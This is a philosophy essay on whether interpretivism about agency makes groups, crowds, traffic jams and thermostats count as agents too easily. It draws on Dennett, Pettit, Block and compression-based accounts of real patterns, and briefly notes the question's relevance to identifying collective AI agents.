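# Does interpretivism make collective agency too cheap?

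## Interpretivism about agency and the charge that it is too generous

Interpretivism (also called interpretationism) is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs and desires, and so is an agent, if treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form, and since the early 2000s others have extended it to groups such as companies, courts and states. Critics raise the overattribution objection, which is that interpretivism implies that far too many things are agents. If successful prediction is enough, they argue, then a crowd or a traffic jam might have a mind.

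The dispute now matters to AI safety researchers too. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has individually. If every busy network met the criterion for collective agency, it would not help researchers identify the dangerous agents.

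### The three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. To predict what an alarm clock will do from the physical stance, you work out what it is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. This takes a lot of work, but it is the only option left if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium (Dennett's example). From the design stance, you assume that the clock works as its makers intended and predict that it will ring at the time shown on the dial, without needing to know what it is made of or whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

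Suppose a woman has set her alarm for five. If she wants to catch the six o'clock train and believes that it leaves on time, she will probably get up when the alarm rings. We make this prediction by taking the intentional stance, which means relying on her beliefs and desires. Physics or an anatomical diagram would be of little practical help in predicting what she will do.

Dennett describes the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behavior. You first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. You then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. By default, you credit it with whatever truths bear on its interests and lie within its experience. You also work out which desires it ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. Finally, you predict that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. You thus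 start from a standard of perfect rationality and lower it as the case requires. To attribute a false belief, you need a special explanation, for instance that someone the agent trusts told it something untrue.

This method can predict a great deal, though it may sound like guesswork. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like this has ever happened, anybody could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and suspend the Secretary, that reporters would write up the news conference, and that readers would send in letters about the editorials. No practicable extension of physics or biology would predict those events.

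### Interpretivism and functionalism

So far the intentional stance is only a method, and someone who thinks that beliefs are brain states could use it too. Dennett makes the further, interpretivist claim that being a believer consists in being a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this method. He contrasts this with the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an inner condition about which outsiders can only make educated guesses. He also denies that the matter is subjective, because although we can choose whether to adopt the stance, whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

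The main rival to interpretivism is functionalism. Strohmaier (2019) sets out both views in *Two theories of group agency*. For a functionalist, an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if it has states that play the right causal roles. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state responds to evidence of rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads to carrying an umbrella. Neurons, silicon or perhaps the procedures of an office might realise that state, but on the versions of functionalism Strohmaier has in mind, it must exist inside the entity. For an interpretivist, an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if an idealised interpreter who knows all of its outward behaviour would successfully predict that behaviour by ascribing them. The entity's inner workings are at best evidence of how it will behave.

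Christopher Peacocke devised a case about which interpretivists and functionalists disagree. A human body has no brain. A computer on Mars does the calculating and controls the body's nerves through a radio transmitter, and the body behaves just like an ordinary person. An interpretivist who looks only at behaviour has to call this marionette an agent. A functionalist also looks at what is inside the body and concludes that it is not an agent, though she might leave open whether the computer is one.

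It is harder to say where the inside of a group begins, because a group has no boundary like the skull. Strohmaier suggests that a member's action counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. For example, a department's library team is behaving outwardly when it puts books on shelves, but its members' discussion of where the books should go is part of the team's inner mechanism.

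Strohmaier then uses this line of argument against interpretivism. In the example, two university committees have exactly the same members, and the rules let each committee dissolve itself or the other just by forming the intention to do so. At a joint meeting, a coin toss settles which committee intends what, and both immediately cease to exist. The members know whether each committee dissolved itself or the other, but an outside interpreter cannot, because the outward behaviour is the same either way, the coin toss makes earlier dispositions useless as a guide, and neither committee still exists to answer questions. An interpretivist could say that there is no fact of the matter, as Dennett allows for some hard cases. Strohmaier replies that everyone at the meeting would give the same account of what happened.

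The case is contrived, and even if it succeeds, it shows that interpretivists draw too few distinctions between the attitudes of groups, which is a different fault from finding too many agents. But the distinction it relies on also matters for the overattribution objection, because an interpretivist who rules out an unwanted agent by inspecting its inner workings has, in effect, become a functionalist.

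### From persons to groups

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* opens with the obvious worry that beliefs and intentions seem to belong to individual minds or brains, and groups appear to have neither. One response is to treat all talk of group attitudes as useful fiction, so that a journalist who writes that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low is saying something false but useful. However, people hold organisations literally responsible for what they meant to do. Treating organisations as having attitudes also helps people predict their behaviour rather well.

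Interpretivism offers group-agency theorists a way to take this talk at face value. If predictive success is what makes something a believer, a group can be one without a brain or consciousness. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen takes this approach in *Groups as Agents* (2015), using companies and navies as examples. She holds that interpreting groups is "just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals" (quoted in Ritchie's 2016 review, also titled *Groups as Agents*). The interpreter assumes that the group is rational, ascribes the attitudes that a rational agent in its position ought to have, and checks whether those attitudes explain and predict what the group does. Tollefsen rejects functionalism partly because people ascribe attitudes to one another perfectly well without knowing anything about internal workings.

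Tollefsen's version is somewhat stricter than it sounds. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she argues that an interpretable agent must have a "rational point of view" from which it deliberates and which is a locus of authority and responsibility. A traffic jam is unlikely to meet this condition. Still, Ritchie points out that the book assumes interpretivism without arguing for it, as Tollefsen openly says, and leaves it unclear who the interpreter is. Ordinary interpreters make mistakes and disagree, and whether a company believes something should not depend on who is interpreting it. Strohmaier's formulation therefore uses an idealised interpreter.

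In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit begin with a robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. An observer ascribes to it a desire for upright cylinders and beliefs about which ones have fallen, then tests the ascription by knocking one over. The robot sets it upright again. List and Pettit apply the same reasoning to organised groups, but add conditions on how rational the group's attitudes must be.

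List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. The agent's "hardware", as List puts it, can be biological, electronic or social. Economists model firms as rational actors, and some theorists of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if ascribing agency is indispensable for explaining what these bodies do, we have a provisional reason to think they really are agents, much as the usefulness of gravity in physics is a reason to believe in gravity.

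Strohmaier classes List and Pettit as interpretivists, but List has since distanced himself somewhat from Dennett. For List, being interpretable as an agent is good evidence of agency but not the same as agency. In *Can AI systems have free will*, List (2025) remarks that Dennett's account makes agency seem "largely in the eye of the beholder" and that many people will find this too interpretivist. List's position only partly answers the charge that interpretivism is too generous. If predictability is good evidence of agency, then a crowd's predictability is good evidence that it is an agent, and the critic can restate the complaint in those terms.

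### The overattribution objection

In its plainest form the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system's behaviour is reliably predictable from the intentional stance, the system is an agent.
2. The behaviour of crowds, traffic jams, ecosystems and loosely connected bots is reliably predictable from the intentional stance.
3. Crowds, traffic jams, ecosystems and loosely connected bots are not agents.
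4. So premise 1 is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an interpretivist who wants to keep premise 1 has to deny premise 2 or premise 3.

Premise 2 is easy to support if the standard of prediction is low. Dennett himself brought up the example of a lectern, which could be said to stay put because it wants to. Strohmaier gives a better example for groups. We can predict humanity's behaviour roughly right by ascribing to it the intention to raise the global temperature. Jørgensen and colleagues note a formal version of the problem. If the modeller may pick any goal, anything counts as an agent pursuing some goal, though the description may then predict nothing.

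Bruno Mölder, another interpretivist, holds that everyday psychology has only ever covered certain kinds of object, and that bodies with empty heads are not among them. This rules out marionettes, but humanity consists of people, whose heads are not empty, so any mistake in ascribing agency to humanity must have a different explanation.

Premise 3 rests almost entirely on common judgement, which is firm about traffic jams but much less firm about a swarm (many AI agents that interact, with or without a coordinator) that has been getting things done for a week.

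Defenders of interpretivism have four main replies. Three of them go after premise 2 by reading "reliably predictable" more strictly.

- The compression reply: the intentional description has to earn its keep as a summary. It should achieve a compression gain, which means that it captures the data in fewer bits than the best rival description does. If a description of a jam in terms of braking distances is shorter, talk of what the jam wants drops out.
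- The rationality reply: the stance treats its object as a rational agent, so its predictions should fail for anything that does not behave like one. The attitudes must fit the evidence, fit one another and lead to suitable action. Humanity fails because, as Strohmaier notes, it also closes coal plants, which is an odd thing to do if you are trying to heat the planet.
- The robustness reply: predictions that hold only while nobody interferes are cheap. A real agent shows counterfactual robustness, in that it goes on pursuing the same goal by new means when circumstances change. List and Pettit's toppled cylinder is a very easy test of this kind.
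- The graded reply: this one leaves premise 2 alone and denies premise 3. Agency comes in degrees, crowds and jams may have a tiny amount of it, and no harm follows. Dennett says of thermostats and people that the differences are "of degree", though he adds that the degree is very great.

A critic will say that the compression, rationality and robustness replies quietly replace premise 1 with a stricter criterion instead of defending it. This objection has some force. But Dennett's definition included "voluminously" from early on, and a 2009 version that List quotes adds "usefully", so the bare criterion in premise 1 was never quite his. It matters more whether the stricter standard sorts the cases correctly, and whether it can do so from behaviour alone, than whether it counts as a reading of interpretivism or a repair.

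### Three questions inside one

People who argue about whether a crowd is an agent are often asking different questions. One may be asking whether there is a real pattern in what the crowd does, meaning a regularity that lets you describe its behavior in fewer bits than a complete list would take. Another may want to know whether the pattern is one of belief and desire. A third may accept both points and ask whether the beliefs and desires belong to the group or to its members.

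Astrology fails because it picks out no real pattern. Dennett says that people whose lives really did go as their horoscopes predicted would be "astrological systems", but that as far as anyone knows there are none. The solar system does have real patterns, but physics describes them better than attributing desires to the planets does, so List does not count it as an agent. He excludes volcanoes and the atmosphere for the same reason.

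An example from the philosopher John Searle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, brings out the question of ownership. People are sitting on the grass on a sunny afternoon. It starts to rain, and they all get up and run for the same shelter. The pattern is real, and beliefs and desires explain it: each person wants to stay dry and believes that the shelter is the place to do it. But each of them would have run anyway, alone. "The crowd wants shelter" is only a loose way of saying so. Now suppose that the runners are actors, and that running for shelter is a scene in their play. They make the same movements, but this time they intend to do it together. (An interpretivist can still tell the two groups apart by changing the circumstances. If the director shouts "cut", the actors stop.)

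Even people who act together may not form a group agent. Searle locates their shared intention in their individual heads, and List says that when workers strike, the locus of agency remains the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) takes the central problem of its subject to be that collective attitudes seem to be more than a sum of individual ones, even though each participant's attitudes are their own.

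The ownership question gives rise to the redundancy challenge, the claim that predictions about a group add nothing to predictions about its members. Someone who presses this challenge can concede that the crowd's movements compress well and look perfectly rational. To answer it, an interpretivist has to compare the group-level prediction with the best prediction anyone can build from the members, and show that the member-based prediction leaves something out.

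## Lecterns and thermostats as supposed believers

Dennett supplied many of the embarrassing examples himself. In *True Believers*, he remarks that the intentional stance works on clams, which stay shut as long as they think something dangerous is nearby. It also helps fruit growers in places with late spring storms, who should plant apple trees that are slow to conclude that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him that lightning wants the best route to the ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better, more obvious route.

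Dennett admits that some of the cases in which we attribute beliefs are metaphors and some are "outright frauds". But he declines to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat that way, because he thinks the sorting would either never end or be settled by decree. He starts instead from the fact that treating them as believers works for all of them, at least a little. He therefore needs an example where it fails, or his definition will exclude nothing.

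### The lectern

Dennett's test case is the lectern in the room where he is lecturing. He supposes that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett concedes that if this makes the lectern a believer, then anything is one.

Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as a believer gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. We knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. (The counterpart in formal models is an agent with constant utility, for which every action is equally good.) In chess, by contrast, the stance does add predictive power. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and you can find those by assuming that your opponent wants to win.

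If a thermostat counts as a believer whenever we find it useful to treat it as one, then whether it is a believer depends on who "we" are. An engineer who understands its wiring gains nothing by thinking about what it wants, but someone with no mechanical aptitude might. The thermostat would then be a believer for that person but not for the engineer, a result Dennett himself finds intolerable.

### Nozick's Martians

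The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an extreme version of this worry. He imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They can calculate the Dow Jones closing average days ahead by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without ever thinking of a broker as wanting anything. The intentional stance adds nothing to their predictive power, so by the standard that excluded the lectern, we would not be believers either, at least from their point of view.

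Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and the Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. The broker could have moved and spoken in countless other ways, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on the same way. All these events are orders for 500 shares, and a Martian who only tracks particles does not know that they have this in common.

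He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, and her side of the call makes it clear that somebody is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including a collision that the driver brakes to avoid. The Martian cannot understand how the human made the prediction from so little information.

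This answer still excludes the lectern, but for a different reason. The test is now whether the behaviour contains a real pattern that you can describe only in terms of belief and desire, rather than whether anyone needs the stance. The lectern's behaviour is regular, but you can describe it fully by saying that heavy things stay where you leave them.

Dennett more or less assumes that no other vocabulary would capture the pattern in the brokers' behaviour. He also argues that the Martians must already have the concepts of belief and desire, because beings who observe, predict and communicate cannot help seeing themselves as believers. He may be right about Martians, but the argument helps little with a crowd or a traffic jam, since nobody has to treat a traffic jam as a partner in conversation.

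### McCarthy's three beliefs

Unlike a lectern, a thermostat does something, and John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) makes the best-known case for taking its beliefs seriously. McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine whenever doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. Whether the ascription is useful is a separate question. It can be useful even when you have the complete program, because you may be unable to observe the program's state, or a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to help.

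McCarthy also set limits on ascribing beliefs to machines. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, new ones should come from observation or inference, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. Under this last rule, we ascribe no beliefs to stones, because they do not change or behave, and the same would apply to the lectern.

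McCarthy ascribes three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle called this his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer and said he admired McCarthy's courage.

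The mockery is a little unfair, because McCarthy says that he is partly being provocative and that we can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them. He finds one modest gain in doing so, which is that the same three beliefs apply to all thermostats, even though they measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms. He also denies that complexity is the deciding factor, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes.

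He tried the idea out on his own heating system. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve had stuck. This is a natural way to describe the fault, but a plumber would have got just as far by asking which sensor was misreading.

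### What Dennett adds to the thermostat

Dennett grants that the thermostat has beliefs but takes away most of their content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, it can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. Its states are about a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler. With a different sensor and output, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

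Dennett then imagines a more capable thermostat. It has an eye that can pick out people huddling and shivering, and an ear, so that you can tell it how cold it is. It knows enough geography to work out that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives the thermostat's internal states a larger role, because they now follow from other states and serve as premises for further conclusions.

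Each addition also rules out interpretations. You could not move this device to a train and use it to control the speed. If you changed its surroundings, it would in effect detect the change and enter a state suited to the new ones. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett thinks we can then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

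Asking how many interpretations fit is useful for groups too. Strohmaier's example of humanity's supposed intention to warm the planet does badly on this test, because the same emissions would also fit a desire for cheap electricity or lots of cement. But Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. He still grants the plain thermostat very thin beliefs, so anyone who objected to its having beliefs at all will still object.

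### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with Dennett about most things but wants to exclude thermostats from the class of believers altogether. Chemical explanations of what an animal does cover more and go deeper than explanations in terms of its wants. Bennett thinks we sometimes have reason to prefer the latter because talk of wants and thoughts can group episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He proposes that we may use such talk only when it does this, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

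A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. The situations in which it acts have no smell or visual pattern in common, but in each of them it can do something that will bring it food. Its movements are alike only in that each gets it food.

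Animals make mistakes, so Bennett loosens this a little. The situation only has to resemble, to the animal's senses, one where food is available, and the movement has to be one that would probably succeed if food were there.

A thermostat that closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below 65 degrees is like the sea creature. Bennett accepts that unity is a matter of degree, but adds that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". McCarthy's observation about the variety of mechanisms does not show the kind of unity Bennett requires. The three beliefs McCarthy attributes to thermostats unify the behaviour of many different thermostats, whereas Bennett is looking for unity among the different things that one animal or machine does.

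In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) was not convinced that this settles anything. One theorist may describe a system as seeking food, while another regards that as an inflated name for a list of automatic responses. Dennett doubts that there is a principled point at which the list becomes a goal, because all systems, including humans, track what is appropriate imperfectly, some better than others.

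Still, both philosophers accept that the interesting question is when we can trust the description to predict responses we have not yet seen. If an animal has only twenty food-getting reflexes, it should fail to find its food when we hide it in a twenty-first way. If it finds the food anyway, the list was too short, and we could have predicted its success from "it wants food" but not from the list. This test of counterfactual robustness requires no knowledge of the animal's nervous system.

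### Pettit's three tests

Pettit took up the same problem with groups in mind in *The Reality of Group Agents* (2009). He proposed three tests that a system's behaviour has to pass before we treat it as an agent's.

A system is systematically perturbable if, when circumstances change, its behaviour changes in the way its supposed goals and beliefs would lead you to expect. The lectern fails this test because if you carry it out to the car park, it does nothing to get back to the centre of the civilised world. A thermostat passes, since it turns on the heating whenever you cool the room.

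Contextual resilience means that the rational pattern survives in unfamiliar settings. Here Pettit's example of a failure is the Sphex wasp. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, leaves it there, goes in to inspect the burrow and then comes out to fetch the cricket. This looks like sensible planning. But if an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow all over again, and it may do so dozens of times. (The wasp may deserve better. Jean-Henri Fabre, who did this in the nineteenth century, also found a colony whose wasps soon gave up the inspection and dragged the cricket straight in.)

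Variable realization means that the pattern does not depend on one particular mechanism. A thermostat fails this test because a single simple mechanism explains everything it does, and once you know the mechanism, describing the thermostat's goal adds nothing. The test is very close to Bennett's unity condition. You have to apply both to one thermostat at a time, because thermostats as a class pass easily.

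Together the tests exclude the lectern, the wasp and the thermostat, each for a different reason. They would include a company that loses its main supplier, finds another and later replaces half its staff while keeping the same goals. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, still lists the flexible pursuit of goals first, but now also requires that members acquiesce in the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", and that the group be able to make and honour commitments. Hardly anything outside organised human life would meet these requirements.

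### Systems rigged from outside

Pettit also excludes systems rigged from outside to behave like agents. One is Peacocke's brainless body, a marionette that a computer on Mars controls by radio. Another is a machine Ned Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. Imagine that a large team lists all the ones in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When you type a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. When you reply, it picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

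Block's machine could carry on any conversation for an hour, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. But he thinks a machine that worked out its own replies, using general methods for learning and solving problems, would have an intelligence of its own.

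Pettit needs a separate clause for this machine because it is perturbable, in that its replies vary with what you type, and resilient, in that the programmers have provided for every odd topic you might raise. It even seems to satisfy Bennett, because the stored replies have nothing in common except that they are sensible. Its reliance on lookup does not seem enough to make it fail variable realization, since the lookup explains none of the replies without the list.

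The marionette is easier to rule out as a believer because it would collapse in a room that blocks radio signals, and a person would not. An interpretivist can discover this without looking inside its head. She might then count the body and the computer on Mars together as the agent. But Peacocke's computer works from a vast, finite set of conditionals specifying what a typical human would do given each possible history and stimulus. This is Block's list again, so the larger system raises the same problem.

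Some philosophers think that the behaviour of Block's machine also reveals its lack of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The sixty-first minute, when the list runs out, would be an obvious time to look for evidence. Block answers that the programmers could prepare a list for a test of any length.

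In practice they could not prepare even the first one. Suppose you had only ten possible remarks to choose from at each of a hundred turns. The list would need 10<sup>100</sup> branches, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett makes the general point in *True Believers* that a system's internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude when you give it ten per cent more inputs or behaviours to handle. Anything that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore produce its replies by a far more compact method. This helps explain why Dennett thinks a purely outward criterion still puts a "severe constraint" on what a believer is like inside.

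On this view, we infer inner structure from a system's performance, and predictive success remains the criterion of belief. This seems to me the interpretivist's best position. Perturbability and resilience fit it well, since both concern what a system does or would do. Bennett's version of the unity condition also fits, because it compares two descriptions of outward behaviour. Variable realization is a borderline case, because Pettit's version of it is about mechanisms.

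Anyone who excludes rigged systems, and so would refuse to call Block's machine a believer even if it existed and behaved perfectly indefinitely, has accepted what Block calls psychologism, the doctrine that internal processing matters in its own right. This doctrine need not be very demanding. Block would count Martians whose psychology was quite unlike ours as intelligent, and insists only that certain ways of producing the behaviour disqualify a system. But an interpretivist who wants to avoid psychologism entirely has to say that the machine would be a believer if somebody could build it.

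Groups provide less exotic cases. A subsidiary may look like a decision-maker to its customers even though its parent company's head office makes every decision. If the subsidiary decides nothing when cut off from head office for a month, it was a marionette. But if head office had left detailed instructions behind, an outside observer would notice nothing wrong until something happened that the instructions did not cover.

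## Traffic jams and the compression test

Dennett's answer to Nozick's Martians assumes that there is a real pattern in the brokers' behaviour, but *True Believers* gives no general way to tell a real pattern from an imagined one. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) provides one, using an idea from the mathematics of data compression. Traffic jams are a good test case because they form, travel and break up in regular ways, researchers have tracked them car by car, and hardly anyone thinks they have minds.

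### Nine hundred dots

Dennett's example is a picture he calls bar code. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, switching between black and white every ten dots, so that five black squares appear. It also flips some dots at random. Dennett printed six versions with different amounts of this noise, and in the noisiest nobody can see the squares.

To let someone reproduce one of the pictures exactly, you could send a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits whatever the picture looks like. Or you could send the rule for the squares, followed by corrections for the dots that break it. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

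The saving depends on the noise. If the program flips each dot with probability p, then even the best code needs, on average,

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits per dot to tell the receiver which dots it flipped. This quantity is the binary entropy. At 1% noise it is about 0.081, so the corrections for all 900 dots take about 73 bits. At 25% they take about 730. At 50% they take the full 900, and because the rule for the squares needs a few bits as well, the description is now slightly longer than the bit map. The same program made the picture, but the pattern no longer helps anyone describe it.

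Dennett uses a cruder code that lists each exception by number (dots 57, 88 and so on). Each number takes ten bits because there are 900 dots.

| Dots flipped | Corrections in the best code | Corrections as a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 bits | 90 bits |
| 25% | 730 bits | 2,250 bits |
| 50% | 900 bits | 4,500 bits |

In two of Dennett's pictures, which have 25% noise, a list of the flipped dots is two and a half times as long as the bit map. Somebody who knew no other code would wrongly conclude that these pictures contain no pattern. A better method is to number all the possible ways of flipping 225 dots out of 900 and send the number of the right one, which takes about 725 bits, compared with 900 for the bit map. So if you fail to compress some data, you may have picked a poor code.

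You can also cheat in the other direction by naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. Dennett answers that a code has to work for every picture of that size, and if every possible picture had a name, the names would be as long as the bit maps.

Dennett does allow one dataset to contain several real patterns. In his example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and makes fewer errors. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide which has found the real pattern.

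### Jams on a ring road

*An accident?* (2008), a release from the Institute of Physics, describes a Japanese experiment in which 22 cars drove around a circular track 230 metres long. The researchers asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. The track had no junctions or narrow stretches, and at first the traffic flowed freely. But drivers kept adjusting their speed slightly to stay a suitable distance from the car ahead. The effects of these adjustments added up until cars briefly stopped.

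The team later repeated the experiment in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya, using a 314-metre circuit and varying the number of cars from 10 to 40 (Tadaki, Kikuchi et al. 2013, *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*). Traffic flowed with 25 cars but could jam with 28 or more. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars travelled backward at about 20 km/h, roughly as fast as jams on real expressways.

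Cars leave a jam at the front while others join at the back, so the jam moves backward even though every car drives forward. The jam on the circuit outlasts any particular set of cars, much as a company outlasts its staff. Wallace (2024) makes a related point in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, arguing that a wave is better described as a moving disturbance of its medium than as something made of the medium. Surviving a complete change of members is therefore poor evidence that a group is an agent.

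A single car can break up such a wave. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring in Arizona and told the drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth out the traffic themselves. Once a wave had formed, one car drove at close to the average speed, slowing only when safety required it. A computer controlled its speed in two of the three experiments, and a trained driver did in the other. The waves died down, fuel consumption fell by up to 40%, and up to 15% more traffic got through. According to a later review, *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave in one run became stable after about 90 seconds and disappeared soon after the controller took over.

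The method also works on an open road, though less completely. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) describes a November 2022 test with one automated car in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Speeds varied half as much over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car as they did ahead of it, but the oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car.

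An imaginative observer might say that the jam had recovered from an attack. The standard models of driving explain its return without any such idea. In one that Hayat and colleagues use, each driver's acceleration is

a × (v<sub>ahead</sub> − v) / gap<sup>2</sup> + b × (V(gap) − v),

where v is the driver's own speed, v<sub>ahead</sub> is the speed of the car in front, V(gap) is the speed that suits the current gap, and a and b are constants. In dense traffic, steady flow is unstable under this rule, so small disturbances grow into waves. A smooth driver damps the waves nearby, but further back the human drivers go on reacting as before. If anything in the equation resembles a desire, it is each driver's preference for a certain speed at a certain distance. The equation contains no term for what the jam prefers.

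### Counting the jam's bits

Suppose a camera records the positions of the 22 cars once a second for 300 seconds, which makes 6,600 readings. Eight bits per reading divide the 230-metre track into 256 steps of about 90 centimetres. That resolution suits the original experiment, where the team read positions off a video to within about half a metre, according to Tadaki and colleagues. The bit map of the whole record is 52,800 bits long.

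The record can also be described with a wave model. Its parameters are where the cars start, how fast they go in free traffic, where the jam begins and how fast it travels backward, which might take a few hundred bits to state. The model gives each car's position only roughly, so the description also has to include corrections. At three bits per reading (an invented figure, for illustration), the corrections take 19,800 bits. The wave model therefore saves about 33,000 bits, so by Dennett's criterion the jam is a real pattern.

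Much of that saving has little to do with jams, because almost any sensible description is much shorter than a bit map. A car is never far from where it was a second ago, so a rule that assumes each car keeps its last speed might need four bits per reading, or 26,400 in all. The wave model saves only about 6,000 bits more.

We could add to the message that the jam wants to move backward. The receiver already knows the jam's direction and speed from the wave model, so this addition shortens none of the 6,600 corrections. Without the wave model, it would tell the receiver which of two directions to expect, which is one bit of information. The jam is a real pattern, but not one of belief and desire, because attributing a desire to it only makes the message longer once the receiver has the wave model.

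Dennett's 1991 criterion does not quite yield this verdict, because it requires only a description shorter than the bit map. The wave model with a desire added is still more than 30,000 bits shorter. A critic could therefore accept everything in *Real Patterns* and still say that interpretivism implies that traffic jams have desires.

### Saving more than the best rival

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, offer a way to rule out the jam's desire. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K(S), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string of data S. A program that outputs the results of a million fair coin tosses has to contain more or less the whole list, while one line of code is enough to output "01" repeated half a million times.

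Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(S|T), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S given T as input. If S is a recording of a conversation and T is a library of statistics about speech, the program can be shorter with T than without it. The difference, K(S) − K(S|T), measures how much information T carries about S.

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in 2007 that we should count as real only the patterns we need for a complete description of the data. Suñé and Martínez accept this aim but show that Ladyman and Ross's definition counts too many patterns as real. In one example, a dataset consists of a random 600-megabyte string written out twice. The first 200 megabytes of the string are a real pattern, since they occur twice. But if another 200 megabytes of unrelated noise are attached to them, the padded version also meets the definition, because it carries information about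 the dataset and nothing shorter could reproduce the whole dataset on its own.

In the improved definition, a pattern Q that carries information about a dataset D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

Q is dispensable if P is simpler and adding Q to P does not shorten the program further. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it is not dispensable. The padded string is dispensable because the unpadded one is simpler and shortens the program just as much.

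We can describe the jam by saying that the slow stretch moves backward at 20 km/h. We could also say that the jam wants to move backward at 20 km/h, believes that the road behind it is open, and does what it believes will get it what it wants. The first description makes the second unnecessary. We could shorten the second by deleting the belief and the reasoning, but "wants to move" would then be just an odd way of saying "moves".

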